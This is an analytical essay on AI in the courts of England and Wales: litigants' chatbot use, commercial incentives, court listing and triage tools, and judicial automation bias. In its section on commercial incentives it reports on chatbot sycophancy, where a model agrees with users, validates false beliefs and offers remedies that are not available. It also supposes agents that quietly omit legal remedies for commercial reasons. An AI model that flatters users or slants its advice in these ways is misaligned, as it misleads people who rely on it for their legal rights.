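JUSTICE also asked the 233 users to share their conversations, and 77 did. They chose which ones to share, so the conversations show the range of uses better than how common each use is. Many asked direct questions about their rights or what to expect in court. Several wanted answers in plain words, and one pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language". Drafting was among the most frequent uses. Some people wanted a letter they had written made more forceful or friendlier, while others had the chatbot write a complaint or refund request from scratch. A bailiff had contacted one person about council tax on a home they had left months earlier, and they wanted a script for the phone call.

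Others wanted reassurance. They said they were frightened of court or worried about losing a job, and some told the chatbot they felt "lost and powerless". Another group used it to check on their lawyers. Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* describes a client who thought it "very unprofessional" that her conveyancing solicitor had used Google Maps to verify a building's height.

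A solicitor would charge for most of this help and would be unlikely to offer some of it, such as a second opinion on the solicitor's own conduct. This helps explain why people might go to AI first even if lawyers were cheaper. But most of these users already knew they had a problem. They came with a dispute, and often a draft, and the chatbot played no part in deciding whether the problem was a legal one. An agent that reads a person's email and raises problems unprompted would play a part in that decision, so the survey can't establish how people would respond to one.

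### Who supplies the help

The tools people use are already commercial. JUSTICE asked about generally available chatbots such as ChatGPT, and private companies run the best-known ones. Hilborne (2026), in *Family law AI tools "could make conflict worse"*, reported that Natalie Byrom, a former technology adviser to HMCTS, found the government and HMCTS increasingly leaving digital and AI services to private providers. The Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, a research body that the Nuffield Foundation founded and co-funds, published her report on family disputes, *Delegated by default?*, in November 2026. Earlier court reforms had deliberately favoured technology that the public sector built and owned. Byrom attributes the change to tight budgets, the disappointing results of HMCTS's £1 billion reform programme and the speed of generative AI, and says the government drifted into it without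 making a decision.

Byrom also looked at the specialist market. The tracker kept by LawtechUK, a body that promotes legal technology, listed eight companies offering family law services. Only three plausibly offered to resolve disputes, and none came under legal services regulation. The Competition and Markets Authority, the consumer and competition regulator, had opened an investigation into one over concerns that it was misleading consumers, though an investigation does not establish that it did. The lack of specialist options may explain why people end up using general-purpose chatbots.

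Charities and public bodies can supply AI help too. Christina Blacklaws, who chairs LawtechUK, argued that advice agencies could use agents to answer questions "day and night", according to Legal Futures' *AI can close the justice gap for people, says LawtechUK head*. An agency would probably still rent its model from a technology company, since the Nuffield Foundation found legal advice organisations already using proprietary models. But the agency would keep some of a gatekeeper's control, because it can write the model's instructions, choose the legal material it searches and decide which remedies it shows a tenant. The premise about commercial supply is therefore close to true for the models but less certain for the services people would deal with.

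### What commercial incentives do to advice

A company's incentives in offering legal help depend on how it earns money from it. A monthly subscription rewards keeping the user, and advertising rewards drawing attention to whatever the advertiser sells. A referral fee, which a law firm pays for each client sent to it, rewards sending the tenant to a firm that pays rather than to a free law centre. Parliament banned these fees in personal injury cases from April 2013, after years of argument that they were inflating the cost of claims. The ban would still stop a solicitor from paying an AI company for injured clients, but it doesn't cover housing or employment cases.

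The passages on gatekeepers that Hilborne quotes describe what private incentives and business models could do, and give no example of an AI tool that steers users for money. The history of referral fees makes the fear of such steering reasonable, but it involved lawyers and claims companies, so it can't show how any AI company behaves today. Two other effects of commercial incentives have more evidence behind them.

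Commercial incentives can affect which legal problems get an AI product at all. Blacklaws told the Westminster Legal Policy Forum that there had been "very limited development" of AI for social welfare law, although it made up almost half of the country's unmet legal need. Social welfare law covers matters such as benefits, debt and housing, where the people who need help have little money to pay for it. A benefits claimant can lose out because no company expects to profit from building the tool she needs, even if nobody has slanted an answer. The Nuffield Foundation similarly concluded that commercial availability seemed to be driving justice bodies' choice of tools, although models built for law were more reliable on UK legal tasks than general-purpose ones, and small models that generate no text could also outperform them in some legal uses.

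The other effect is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. JUSTICE says there is evidence that training chatbots to be friendly and validating makes them more likely to make mistakes and reinforce false beliefs. People who seek comfort and legal advice in the same conversation may therefore get worse advice. Companies have a reason to make their products pleasant to use, but sycophancy can also be an unintended result of training that they would like to remove.

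Byrom thinks the danger is greatest in family cases, which are emotional and involve people who often must keep dealing with each other. In the passages Hilborne quotes, she cites research that using these tools even once can distort people's social judgement and make them less inclined to repair a relationship. She warns that chatbots could make parents who began in good faith uncompromising, just as policymakers are trying to steer them towards conciliation. Chatbots could also encourage domestic abusers and people who sue to harass, and help them quickly produce convincing court papers in bulk.

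Byrom presents this as a risk, and the account is plausible, but it doesn't establish that family cases have become more bitter. Some conversations in the JUSTICE study point the other way, because users asked for less confrontational wording. A chatbot can help a parent who wants to calm things down as well as one who wants to win. If sycophancy mostly strengthens whatever attitude a user arrives with, its effect on family courts will depend on how people feel when they open the chatbot, and many will open it just after an argument.

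Sycophancy also changes the gatekeeper argument. The Law Society feared tools that serve the company at the user's expense, for instance by hiding a remedy. A sycophantic tool shows the user too many remedies, including some that aren't available to her. This pleases her at first, but the harm comes later, when a judge rejects her claim or the other parent stops answering her messages.

### What users can and cannot see

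Rania Bouzekrai, a law student at the University of Sussex, described a typical difficulty in *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk* (2026). A tenant came to the university's housing clinic with nine legal grounds for a dispute that went back to 2022, including late protection of her deposit, missing safety certificates and noise. The problems were real and the structure was logical, but the clinic found some of the advice incomplete and some of it "subtly but significantly off". Bouzekrai inferred from the style that AI had helped. This is one client, and the faults may have been honest errors. But the tenant had read the advice closely enough to build a case on it without noticing them. She would have been no better placed to notice a remedy that someone had left out on purpose, because nothing in the text would have shown that it was missing.

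However, the average chatbot user in the JUSTICE survey used more than three sources, and some used AI to scrutinise their solicitor's choices. A tenant whose AI agent omits the penalty may still hear about it from Citizens Advice or a friend.

The Nuffield Foundation notes that outsiders can't inspect a proprietary model's internal workings or training data but can still test its behaviour. Researchers could also submit the same deposit problem a thousand times with small changes to the tenant's income, postcode or tone, and count how often the penalty appears and which firms the tool recommends. The counts would reveal patterns that no single user could detect. Personalised agents would be harder to test this way because each one works from its owner's emails and past instructions, which a test account lacks.

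The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* gives a hint of what the public worries about. The board, which oversees the regulators of the legal professions, commissioned research on the safeguards that people expect from AI legal tools and published it in June 2026. People wanted five protections:

- a minimum guarantee of accuracy
- no consequential action without their informed consent
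- human oversight at all times
- redress for harm
- protection of their safety and personal information

None of the five is a right to know who pays the company behind the tool. This may be because of how the researchers framed the subject, or because it doesn't occur to people that a chatbot might earn a commission.

The gatekeeper argument also assumes that nothing else corrects the design choices. That assumption is weak for chatbots in 2026, because nearly all users had other help and each had to carry out the advice personally. An agent removes many of those chances to get a second opinion. A tenant who has to write her own letter may show it to her brother first, but she probably won't if her agent has already sent it. The argument is therefore stronger for the future the Law Society described than for the tools people have now, and it gets stronger as people delegate more.

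### Help for people who now get none

Most people with an everyday legal problem don't see a solicitor, and the 2023 government survey suggests that most don't see any other adviser either. Respondents were more than three times as likely to go to a body such as their council, Citizens Advice or a trade union as to a law firm. If the ratio was only slightly above three, only about one in six went to such a body. For people who get no advice, using AI as a way into the justice system may be better than having no way in, even if the AI is flawed.

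The deposit rule shows how even a biased agent could leave tenants better informed than they are now. Suppose 100 tenants have an unprotected deposit, and 5 of them would find out about the penalty on their own. Suppose they all then use an agent from a company that wants to avoid annoying landlords, and it mentions the penalty to only 30 of them. Six times as many tenants would know their rights as before, but the biased design would leave 70 worse off than they would be with an honest agent. The Law Society's predictions of the largest expansion of legal capability in history and of a new layer of invisible gatekeeping could therefore both come true at the same time.

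That calculation assumes that the five tenants who would have found out anyway are among the thirty. If they now ask the agent instead of a better source, some of them may be worse off, and people who used to rely on better sources have the most to lose from a biased agent. Byrom raises this problem when she warns that general-purpose AI could displace good online guidance, which took decades of investment to build.

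JUSTICE suggests that the justice gap may be widening for women, older people and the unemployed, because they use chatbots less. The survey supports the claim that they use chatbots less, but this does not necessarily leave them worse off in absolute terms. A pensioner is not harmed when her neighbour gets good advice from a chatbot, unless the neighbour is also her landlord and uses that advice in a dispute with her. She would also be worse off if the council closed its advice line on the assumption that everyone now uses AI.

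### Better papers and more of them

In the August lecture, Vos defended AI-drafted court papers from a judge's perspective. He said his colleagues found many of the AI-written pleadings and skeleton arguments of litigants in person generally better than anything such litigants had produced before. Pleadings set out each side's case, and a skeleton argument outlines the legal points for a hearing. He accepted that these papers need careful scrutiny, but said the long documents of an earlier generation did too. *The Times* had just reported that AI was encouraging people to put everything, including the "kitchen sink", into their employment claims. Vos replied that he remembered the same habit from his own practice, which ended 17 years ago. He thinks critics of AI often hold it to a standard they don't apply to people.

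Solicitors on the other side of these cases are more critical of AI use. The owner of a family law firm told the Law Gazette that hallucinations were "becoming a nightmare", after a litigant in person produced a list of ChatGPT citations that were "all rubbish" and took a long time to check. David Robinson of Wildcat Law described long emails with no real legal point, and letters that applied American law. Some of the false material came from other solicitors. Paul Maddock and Shaun Johnson, lawyers at DWF, blamed AI for a rise in claims without merit, which others now call "legal spam". Richard Dawson, who advises law firms on AI, complained that a public chatbot never tells a user that a claim has no merit.

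"Never" is too strong. Dawson's best-known example, a judge who receives a fluent 17-page statement full of fictional cases at 9.04 on a Monday morning, reads like an illustration rather than a report of a particular hearing. But the complaints are specific enough to take seriously, and the two accounts could both be true, because a document can be clearer and better organised than earlier ones and still cite a case that doesn't exist. A judge who remembers forty handwritten pages with no structure will notice the improvement, while the opposing solicitor, who has to look up every citation, will notice the errors. Both are also recalling the cases that struck them, so a fair test would take litigants' papers from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, remove the dates and have judges mark them separately for clarity and for accuracy.

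The extra work also falls on someone other than the person who gets the free help. If a father uses a chatbot to write a 17-page statement, the mother's solicitor reads it at the mother's expense. Solicitors may resent the work, but they can usually bill for it, so the client has the stronger complaint. DWF's lawyers sensibly recommend answering such litigants firmly but clearly and fairly, though this doesn't reduce the bill by much.

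The number of claims matters as well as their quality. In February, Vos predicted many more civil claims, because AI can create them for free and the cost of a lawyer used to hold them back. By August he was saying that the increase had happened and that it improved access to justice, provided the courts find ways to process the additional cases with AI's help. If they don't, waiting times will grow. For example, if a court can deal with 100 cases a week and AI raises the number it receives from 100 to 110, after a year it has 520 extra cases waiting, and a new claimant waits more than five weeks longer. Whether the wider access is worth the delay depends on how many of the additional claims are good ones, which nobody has counted.

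### A public way in

The Law Society proposed its own answer to the gatekeeper problem in 2025, more than a year before its warning: an AI-backed one-stop platform. By the definition used in this argument, that platform would also be a gatekeeper. Somebody would have to decide whether it treats a mouldy flat as a legal problem, whether it first suggests a letter, the council or the court, and how many screens a tenant must go through to reach each option.

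Public ownership would change the incentives but not remove them. The Ministry of Justice pays for the courts and is under pressure to save money, so a platform it ran might steer users towards settling or doing nothing. This problem is most serious when the opponent is the state, because a man who has lost his disability benefit, for example, would be asking one part of government whether to challenge another. However, he could use freedom of information law to ask how a public platform ranks its suggestions, and could go to court if the ranking were unlawful. He has no comparable way to question the design of a commercial chatbot.

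The Law Society has an interest in where the platform sends people. The report that contains the proposal describes small local firms as the first point of access to legal help for many people, and calls protecting those firms vital (Law Society, 2025). A platform that treated a high street solicitor as the normal next step would suit the Law Society's members. It might also suit a tenant facing eviction, but someone chasing a £200 refund would do better with a template letter.

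A public platform would also have to attract people who already use ChatGPT. Byrom's warning about displaced guidance applies here, because good public information was online before chatbots arrived and people are leaving it anyway. One way around this would be to build the platform for agents as well as people, so that a commercial agent could look up the official list of remedies for an unprotected deposit and show it to the tenant. The agent's developer would still have to choose to use that list, unless the law required it.

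## Agents in court administration and the meaning of a "routine" case

Somebody at the court has to check each claim, put it in a queue and assign it a judge and a hearing date, whether it comes from a solicitor, a tenant or a tenant's agent. The Law Society's "hidden brain" prediction concerns this work. According to the passage that Hilborne quotes, if agents ranked cases and decided how each should proceed, the most influential decisions about justice might happen "inside automated systems that few people see, understand or can challenge".

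Suppose two assault trials need the same courtroom in March. An agent predicts that the first will take three days and the second six, so it books the first and moves the second to September. By then the main witness in the second case has stopped responding to the police, and the prosecution drops the charge. The case has ended because of a scheduling decision, without anyone weighing the evidence.

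Even without AI, most county court claims end without a trial, so more of them have long ended through forms and deadlines than through a judge's decision. Listing officers, the court staff who arrange hearings, also work out of public view. An agent would differ mainly in scale, because one bad rule could affect every court in the country at once. It could also record each choice and the reasons for it, which would make the choices easier to challenge if HMCTS let people see the record.

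### Where administration ends

An administrative decision is about running the service, such as which room to use or when to send a reminder. A judicial decision settles the parties' rights or uses the court's legal powers to control a case. A party can usually ask a judge to reconsider a judicial decision.

Labelling a case "routine" can affect which safeguards apply when AI handles it. Vos wants to resist "autonomous judicial decision-making by machines" unless the parties give fully informed consent, according to the text of an August speech (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2026). Nobody suggests requiring consent for administrative tasks such as booking a room. *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (O'Reilly, 2026) sets out HMCTS's nine principles for AI. Under a similar rule among them, AI systems will not make decisions where human oversight is "essential" to fairness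 and judicial independence, but the rule doesn't specify which decisions those are.

Judges treat listing, or fixing dates for hearings and trials, as their responsibility, although it looks administrative. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *National Listing Framework* took effect in the criminal courts on 1 October 2026, four days before the Law Society published its warning. At the first substantive hearing in the Crown Court, the judge assigns the case to a priority tier based on the "human impact of delay", the likely effect of waiting on the people involved and on the fairness of the trial. The judge also decides whether the trial gets a fixed date or a short window. Listing officers then carry out those decisions. In Australia, by contrast, the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *AI in courts and tribunals* groups case allocation with general court processes, separately from judicial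 decision-making.

The English approach fits the assault example better, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. If the judge allows a two-week window, choosing between Tuesday and Thursday is an administrative matter unless the main witness has chemotherapy on Thursdays. Whoever picks the day needs to know about the chemotherapy and understand why it matters. The framework also covers only criminal cases, so it doesn't protect a tenant whose possession hearing an agent might one day schedule.

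Who makes a decision also doesn't show whether it is judicial, because some court staff who are not judges make judicial decisions. In February, the government said in a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament's website, *Court Modernisation* (2026), that it would expand a team of specialised staff with delegated judicial powers to every Crown Court to keep cases moving.

It is also unclear which incomplete claims are routine. Employment tribunal staff must reject a claim form that lacks the claimant's name or address, and software could make that check. But if a form "cannot sensibly be responded to", the rules leave the rejection to a judge. In the county court, a claimant who misses the deadline for the trial fee loses the claim automatically, without a judge looking at it. The law therefore already allows claims to end automatically where the test has a yes-or-no answer and the claimant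 can apply to have the claim restored.

An agent could extend the automatic ending of cases to tests that have no clear-cut answer. A homeowner might write on her claim form only that the builder "didn't do the roof properly". A judge could order her to say what was wrong with it, but an agent told to return incomplete claims might send the form back with a standard message, and she might give up. If the six-year time limit for a contract claim runs out before she tries again, she will have lost the case because of a clerical step.

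### What the courts have in 2026

David Lammy, the Lord Chancellor and Deputy Prime Minister, announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Court at London Tech Week on 9 June. According to the Ministry of Justice's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, they are meant to help legal professionals with "routine casework, including research and case analysis". This is a fairly broad use of "routine", since research and case analysis take up much of a barrister's working life. According to the New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026), developers had not yet built the assistants, which must pass trials in controlled environments before they are used. The Law Gazette quoted Lammy as saying, "We are not in a place where we want AI agents adjudicating."

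The listing tool is further along. The UK Parliament statement in February described pilots at Preston and Isleworth Crown Courts, where the tool was meant to give listing officers better information about how long cases would take. Computer Weekly describes a tool of this kind, J-AI, as a listing assistant based on NHS technology that flags cases needing action from the court. But in June the ministry wrote that judges were "already planning to use" a new tool to identify trial-ready cases and group similar hearings, which sounds like an earlier stage than a pilot. The June announcement may concern a later version or a wider rollout.

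Transcription has spread furthest. Every probation officer in England and Wales now has Justice Transcribe, which records and transcribes meetings with offenders. The ministry expects it to save the equivalent of 18,750 calendar days a year. Judges in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber are trying a version for hearings, which the ministry will then consider for other courts and tribunals. The Justice AI Unit, which promotes these tools inside the ministry, reports less administrative work and faster preparation of decisions in the early pilots. In April, *His Majesty's Courts & Tribunals Service to trial Justice Transcribe service* (So, 2026) reported a plan to test it in the Crown Court, where it could give victims free transcripts.

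According to Rose, Sackman told City lawyers in September that the Ministry of Justice was adopting transcription and case summary tools for judges. In an April infographic, HMCTS (2026) had described summaries, AI search and anonymisation as uses it was still exploring. Judges also have Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, according to the Nuffield Foundation. The ministry's *AI Action Plan Explorer* records that all its staff have Copilot's chat version.

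| Tool | Latest known status | Acts or suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot for judges and ministry staff | Live | Drafts and summarises on request |
| Justice Transcribe in probation | Live | Writes a record of the meeting |
| Justice Transcribe in immigration and asylum hearings | Pilot | Writes notes for the judge |
| Justice Transcribe in the Crown Court | Trial announced in April | Would write transcripts |
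| AI listing tool | Pilots at Preston and Isleworth | Suggests; judges and staff decide |
| Case summaries for judges | Exploration in April, "adopting" in September | Summarises |
| AI search and anonymisation | Exploration in April | Finds or edits text |
| AI for magistrates' courts' legal advisers and judges | Pilot announced | Would assist |
| Crown Court legal assistants | Announced in June, not yet built | Would assist |

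On these descriptions, none of the tools lists a trial, rejects a form or chooses a case's path without a person, so the "hidden brain" remains a prediction. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan for Justice* made 2026 the year to "scale what works", after a first year of foundations and pilots. Progress has been uneven. General office software and AI tools for probation notes have reached scale, but the tools built for courts mostly haven't. The plan also included a chatbot to help separated parents agree arrangements for their children. Legal Futures' *From dispute resolution to listing* reports that it included the possible use of AI on the 8 million paper forms that HMCTS receives each year. An agent that reads those forms would come much closer to the Law Society's prediction than one that takes notes.

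The listing tool may in time be followed by AI that predicts which cases will "crack", the courts' word for a trial that falls through at a late stage, often because the defendant pleads guilty. Good listing officers already make such guesses. Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice and head of the judiciary, raised the possibility before a House of Lords committee in June. She described the division of labour as "AI doing the laundry so that judges can do the art".

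These predictions can be self-fulfilling. If the tool marks a case as likely to crack, the court may give it a less certain date. A longer or more uncertain wait makes witnesses more likely to withdraw, and if the case then collapses, the data will show a correct prediction. A human officer can make the same mistake, but software trained on its own results would repeat it in every court. One remedy is to ignore the prediction in a random share of cases and compare the results. The ministry's February and June announcements include no results from the pilots.

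Bad data is another problem. Legal Futures' *AI users in justice system should be under duty to act responsibly* reports researchers' warning that the justice system "has more data gaps than any other public service". Andrew Thomas KC, vice chair of the Criminal Bar Association, also pointed in the Law Gazette to the ministry's record on large IT projects, including serious problems with the Common Platform, the criminal courts' case system.

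The government is spending more than £50 million to digitise the county court, which would improve the data. It says cases on its existing online services for money and damages claims move through their early stages three times faster. People with straightforward claims may be more likely to use the online form, which could explain some of the gain.

### Five kinds of case

People discussing the October report have described five types of case as suitable for agents: probate, debt recovery, small claims, road traffic penalties and employment tribunal claims. Courts and tribunals handle many cases of each type and use standard forms for them. The five types otherwise have little in common, and some are much better suited to agents than others.

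Probate confirms who has authority to deal with a dead person's property. Usually nobody objects, so the main work is checking the will, the death certificate and the figures. But holes left by a missing staple in the corner of a will can lead the registry to ask whether somebody has removed a page. An agent working from a scan would have to notice the holes and have been taught that they may mean a page is missing.

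Debt recovery is the next best candidate, because most defendants never reply or admit that they owe the money. But a defendant who doesn't reply may have no defence, or may have moved house and never seen the claim.

"Road traffic penalties" covers two different systems. Parking fines are civil matters, and drivers appeal to a specialist tribunal. Speeding is a crime, and under the single justice procedure one magistrate, with a legal adviser, can deal with a case on the papers without a hearing. The procedure's use for minor offences is a warning about routine cases, even though no AI was involved. In 2024 the Magistrates' Association called for prosecutors to read defendants' explanations before their cases came up. The same year, the Chief Magistrate ruled that train companies had unlawfully used the procedure to prosecute passengers over fares. This affected an estimated 74,000 convictions,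 in cases that had presumably looked routine to the people who processed them.

A low-value claim can still be complicated. A £600 dispute over whether a builder caused a crack in a wall may need an expert, while a £2 million invoice that nobody disputes needs almost no legal work. An agent's mistakes are cheaper to correct when the sum is small, but it is also less likely that anyone will pay a lawyer to find them.

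Employment claims are the weakest of the five candidates. A worker dismissed after four months might tick the box for unfair dismissal and add that her manager kept making remarks about her age. An agent that read only the boxes could mark the case as hopeless, because four months is too short for an ordinary unfair dismissal claim. It would miss her claim for age discrimination, which requires no minimum period of service and has no fixed limit on compensation.

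### Calling a case routine

An official who sends a case to the automated queue has decided that nothing in it needs a person's attention. To decide this correctly, the official has to know which facts would matter and check that they are absent, which takes some of the legal judgement the queue was supposed to save. Calling a case "routine" is therefore a conclusion about it, so a machine that sorts cases into routine and difficult makes a decision about every case, even if a judge later decides all the difficult ones.

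Debt cases are a hard test of this argument. In an invented example, a woman owes £1,800 on a credit card. On the court's form she admits the whole debt, states her income and offers £20 a month. In the box for anything else, she writes, "I was in hospital from January to April and only opened the letters when I got home."

By the usual measures, this case is very routine. Fixed-rule software would identify an admission and an offer, and pass the case on for judgment. If the lender rejects the borrower's offer, the rules already let a court officer set the instalments without a hearing for debts up to £50,000, and either side can then ask a judge to reconsider the decision.

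The sentence about the hospital could mean several things:

- It may change nothing, because she owes the money and has since recovered.
- Her stated income may be sick pay that is about to stop, so that even £20 a month is too much.
- She may have missed the letter before claim, and with it the chance to agree a plan before court costs were added to the debt.
- If she was receiving treatment for a mental health crisis, a statutory scheme may entitle her to a pause in most interest, charges and enforcement.
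- If she still cannot make decisions about the case, she needs someone to act for her, and her admission may have no legal effect.

Careful reading cannot establish which of these is true, so the sensible response is to ask her. An agent could do that the same afternoon, in plain language and at almost no cost. A clerk with several hundred forms to clear might not notice the sentence. The example therefore counts against fixed rules and rushed staff at least as much as against agents. It also shows how much the instructions matter, because an agent told to finish as many cases as possible has no reason to ask a question that will keep one open.

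Defenders of automation can answer that the court doesn't need to identify routine cases perfectly, because it could treat a case as routine until someone objects and then give it to a person. This works for a company that disputes an invoice, but it works badly for someone who doesn't know that her stay in hospital matters, since she is the least likely to object. Alternatively, the court could send every form with writing in the free-text box to a human reader. This is safer, but if 40 people in 100 write something, most of it irrelevant, the court keeps much of the work it hoped to avoid. It could also miss people who are ill but leave the box empty.

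The argument is therefore right that sorting requires judgement, but that doesn't mean a person must sort every case. Staff already sort cases, with little controversy. How many mistakes each method makes, and who is harmed by them, matters more than whether sorting counts as judgement.

### A hundred missed cases

Suppose a court receives 100,000 debt cases, and 1,000 of them involve a vulnerability that isn't obvious from the form's tick boxes. An agent does the triage, meaning that it sorts the cases and sends some of them to a person. If it finds 90% of the 1,000, it finds 900 and misses 100:

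1,000 × (1 − 0.90) = 100

The agent will also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,000 cases, staff receive another 4,950 files, for a total of 5,850. About 15% of these involve a real vulnerability. At ten minutes per file, staff need 975 hours to read the flagged files, compared with nearly 16,700 hours to read all 100,000.

Whether 100 missed cases is a bad result depends on how many staff would miss. If staff who read everything found 95% of the vulnerable people, they would miss 50, half as many as the agent. If they were tired and found only 70%, they would miss 300, and the agent would miss 200 fewer. These figures are all invented, and the second set is no less plausible than the first. A court could measure its staff's actual rate by planting test files among the real ones and counting how many they catch.

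The calculation should also include delay. If triage shortens every case by four weeks, then for each of the 100 people it misses, 1,000 cases end four weeks sooner. For 1,000 companies waiting for ordinary invoices, that is a minor gain and hardly justifies a judgment against someone who was too ill to respond. The gain matters more if the creditors are self-employed people who can't pay their rent until the money arrives. The human impact of delay, the principle judges now apply to criminal listing, would be a better guide here than the average waiting time.

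Mistakes are also easier for a court to put right than delays, because it can set aside a wrong judgment but cannot give back a lost month. The person has to know about the judgment and apply to have it set aside, however, and someone whose illness the agent missed may be too ill to do either.

The 100 are unlikely to be random, because an agent will easily spot the word "hospital" but will more often miss people who write little, write in poor English or describe an illness as "a bad few months". The same sort of people would lose out each time, while the overall figure of 90% would still look good.

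That figure is hard to check. The agent leaves 94,150 cases unflagged, and 100 of them are mistakes. An inspector who reads a random sample of 1,000 unflagged cases would expect to find about one mistake, and about a third of the time would find none. To test the claim properly, the court would have to read many thousands of files, which is the work the automation was meant to avoid.

The court could also set the agent to flag cases more readily. It might then identify 98% of the vulnerable people and wrongly flag 20% of everyone else. It would miss only 20 vulnerable people, but staff would have 20,780 files to read, more than three times as many as before. Choosing between the two settings means deciding whether identifying 80 more vulnerable people justifies the extra staff time. A software supplier could make that choice without anyone at the court regarding it as a judicial decision.

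### China, Estonia and the United States

The Law Society also looked abroad for signs of what might come. Estonia is the source of the best-known story about AI judges. In March 2019, Wired reported that the Estonian justice ministry wanted a "robot judge" to decide small claims of less than €7,000. The ministry denied this in February 2022, saying that the public sector had never had such a project or even the ambition for one. The ministry was looking for ways to automate procedural steps. The story still circulates, probably because it is short and Estonia's reputation for digital government makes it believable.

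Estonia has a simplified electronic procedure for payment orders. A creditor can use it to claim a modest debt, and if the debtor objects, the case can move to ordinary court proceedings. The procedure is close to the English default judgment and has the same weakness, which is that a debtor who is in hospital when the papers arrive may not object in time.

China set up an internet court in Hangzhou in 2017, and others in Beijing and Guangzhou the following year. The Justice Speakers Institute notes that people can file claims and mediate online, but these courts still have human judges. In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued an opinion that allows AI to assist judges but not to decide cases in their place, however advanced it becomes. Parties may also refuse the AI's help. As a policy document, the opinion is weak evidence of what happens in thousands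 of local courts. Chinese courts also work under the leadership of the Communist Party, so a tool that suits them could be unacceptable to judges in England and Wales, whose independence from government is part of the constitution.

The United States has no single court system, because each state runs its own courts and many counties choose their own software. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which supports those courts, has formed an AI policy group with Thomson Reuters' research institute. The group has been working on guardrails for agents, according to the NCSC's *Agentic AI in legal settings*. Thomson Reuters has a commercial interest in the subject, so the guardrails will deserve a close reading when they appear.

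Some American court offices already let software make entries in the court record. In 2018, the clerk's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, began using software that reads electronically filed documents, classifies them and enters them in the record. This is a narrow task with a fixed goal, far from a "self-driving justice system", but it goes further than anything in the English table because the software makes the entry itself. If the software classified a debtor's letter as general correspondence when it was her defence, the court could enter judgment against her for failing to reply.

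## What counts as a human decision

A judge still signs the judgment at the end of a case, however much of the earlier work machines do. In a passage that Hilborne quotes, the Law Society suggested that the signature may matter less than the question of which people or systems steered the case towards its result.

People other than the judge have always steered cases. Barristers choose which cases to cite, and solicitors choose which documents to put in front of the court. But a contested hearing usually has two sides, and each has a reason to point out what the other left out. An AI summary has no opposing side to do this, and it could repeat the same omission in every court, as a bad listing rule could. The Law Society's question is therefore fair, but it leaves open when a judge stops being the person who decides.

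### Four ways to decide an eviction

Take a landlord who wants to evict a tenant over £1,800 of unpaid rent. Some grounds for eviction leave the judge no choice, but on the ground this landlord uses, the judge may order it only if it is reasonable. The file runs to 300 pages. Page 212 is an email in which the letting agent tells the tenant to hold back the rent until someone mends the boiler. The judge could use AI in this case to different degrees:

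| | What the AI does | What the judge must know | What the judge must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided decision | Nothing | The evidence and both sides' arguments | Weigh them and give reasons |
| AI summary | Shortens the file | What the summary may have left out | Read the original documents on the points that matter |
| AI draft | Writes the reasons, perhaps with a conclusion | Whether the evidence supports each step | Reach her own view before relying on the draft |
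| AI outcome | Recommends for or against eviction | Enough of the case to see why the answer might be wrong | Reject the recommendation if it is wrong |

A decision made without AI can still be a poor one. The single justice procedure, the paper-only route for minor offences, is evidence of how little attention a human decision can involve. *Future for AI, Machine Learning and Assistive Technology in the Justice System* (Buckland, 2025) reports that the procedure received 3,102,392 cases between April 2019 and September 2023, or about 690,000 a year. They included the prosecution of a pensioner with Alzheimer's disease over £3.34 owed to the vehicle licensing agency. A magistrate decides every case, although Sir Robert Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor, calls the procedure automated. He blames its failures on the people operating it.

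The danger with a summary is omission. The judiciary's guidance treats summarising as a useful job for AI but warns against using it for legal research and analysis, according to *AI and the Judiciary*, a briefing by the law firm Wiggin. Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, draws a similar line in Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. But choosing what to cut from 300 pages is itself a kind of analysis. If the summary records only that the tenant "stopped paying in March", it is accurate, but the judge can't learn about the boiler email from it. One simple precaution would be to send the summary to both sides before the hearing. That would work well if the tenant had a lawyer, but less well if she represented herself and didn't realise that page 212 helped her.

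Two judges could use the same AI drafting tool differently. One hears the case, decides that eviction would be unreasonable, writes down why and has the AI turn her notes into paragraphs, which is close to dictating to a secretary. The other opens a draft that already ends with an eviction order and looks for mistakes. She might change 200 words without asking whether the conclusion is right, so the number of edits is a poor measure of who decided.

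The Court of Appeal faced a similar problem without AI in *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013). A judge had copied nearly all of his judgment from the winning side's written submissions. The court criticised him but let the judgment stand, because his own additions showed that he had considered the other side's case. The eviction judge could pass that test if she dealt with the boiler email in her own words. The test is less reliable for AI drafts, because a model can write a convincing paragraph about the losing side's arguments.

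Some judges avoid the difficulty by not using AI to prepare their reasons. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* quotes the Supreme Court of Victoria's position that AI is not used to prepare reasons because it "does not engage in a reasoning process". An American judge, writing in Law360's *Judges On AI*, does not let AI draft opinions and does their own analysis before and after using AI for any other task.

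Approving an outcome is the hardest case. In his August lecture in Sydney, *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, Vos (2026) imagined a judge with 1,000 machine-made decisions to approve, and thought economic and time pressure would inevitably lead the judge to approve them. At ten minutes each, the decisions would take 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. At 30 seconds each, which is too little time to find page 212, the judge could finish in a long day.

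A sensible test is whether the judge would have decided the other way if the evidence had called for it, whatever the AI suggested. To pass, she needs enough knowledge of the case to spot a problem with the AI's suggestion, enough time to look for one and the authority to reject the suggestion. A single judgment won't show whether she passed, because she could pass while agreeing with the AI or fail despite rewriting every sentence. A court could find out more by including deliberately wrong recommendations in a training exercise.

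### Whether people correct AI or defer to it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. EDRM's *Navigating AI in the Judiciary*, a set of guidelines for American judges, links it to anchoring, in which the first answer someone sees pulls their own answer towards it. The guidelines also warn of confirmation bias, where a judge accepts an AI result because it fits what she already thought. A judge who decides before reading the AI draft avoids much of the anchoring, but may then accept the draft too readily if it agrees with her.

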